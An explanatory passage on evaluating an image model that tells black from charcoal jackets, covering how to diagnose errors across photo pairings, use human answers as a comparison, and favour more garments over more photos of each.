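Four photographs of each jacket give 16 ways to pair a picture of the black jacket with one of the charcoal jacket. If the model picks the black jacket in 12 of these pairs, the photographs in the other four may show why it failed there. If all four include the same photograph of the black jacket, that photograph probably caused the errors, perhaps because it was taken in strong sunlight. If the errors are spread over many photographs, the two shades may be too similar for the model to tell apart reliably.

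The human answers help explain the model's errors. If people also choose wrongly from the photographs but correctly from the garments, the photographs are misleading, and the site could ask sellers for better ones. If people choose correctly from the photographs, the error comes from the model.

Adding garments improves precision more than adding photographs of each garment, just as adding original pairs improves it more than adding variants. Schumann and colleagues have about 80 pictures of each person, which is excellent for studying lighting, but 19 people can't represent everyone. For a site that sells thousands of garments, a hundred garments with four photographs each would be more informative than ten with forty each.
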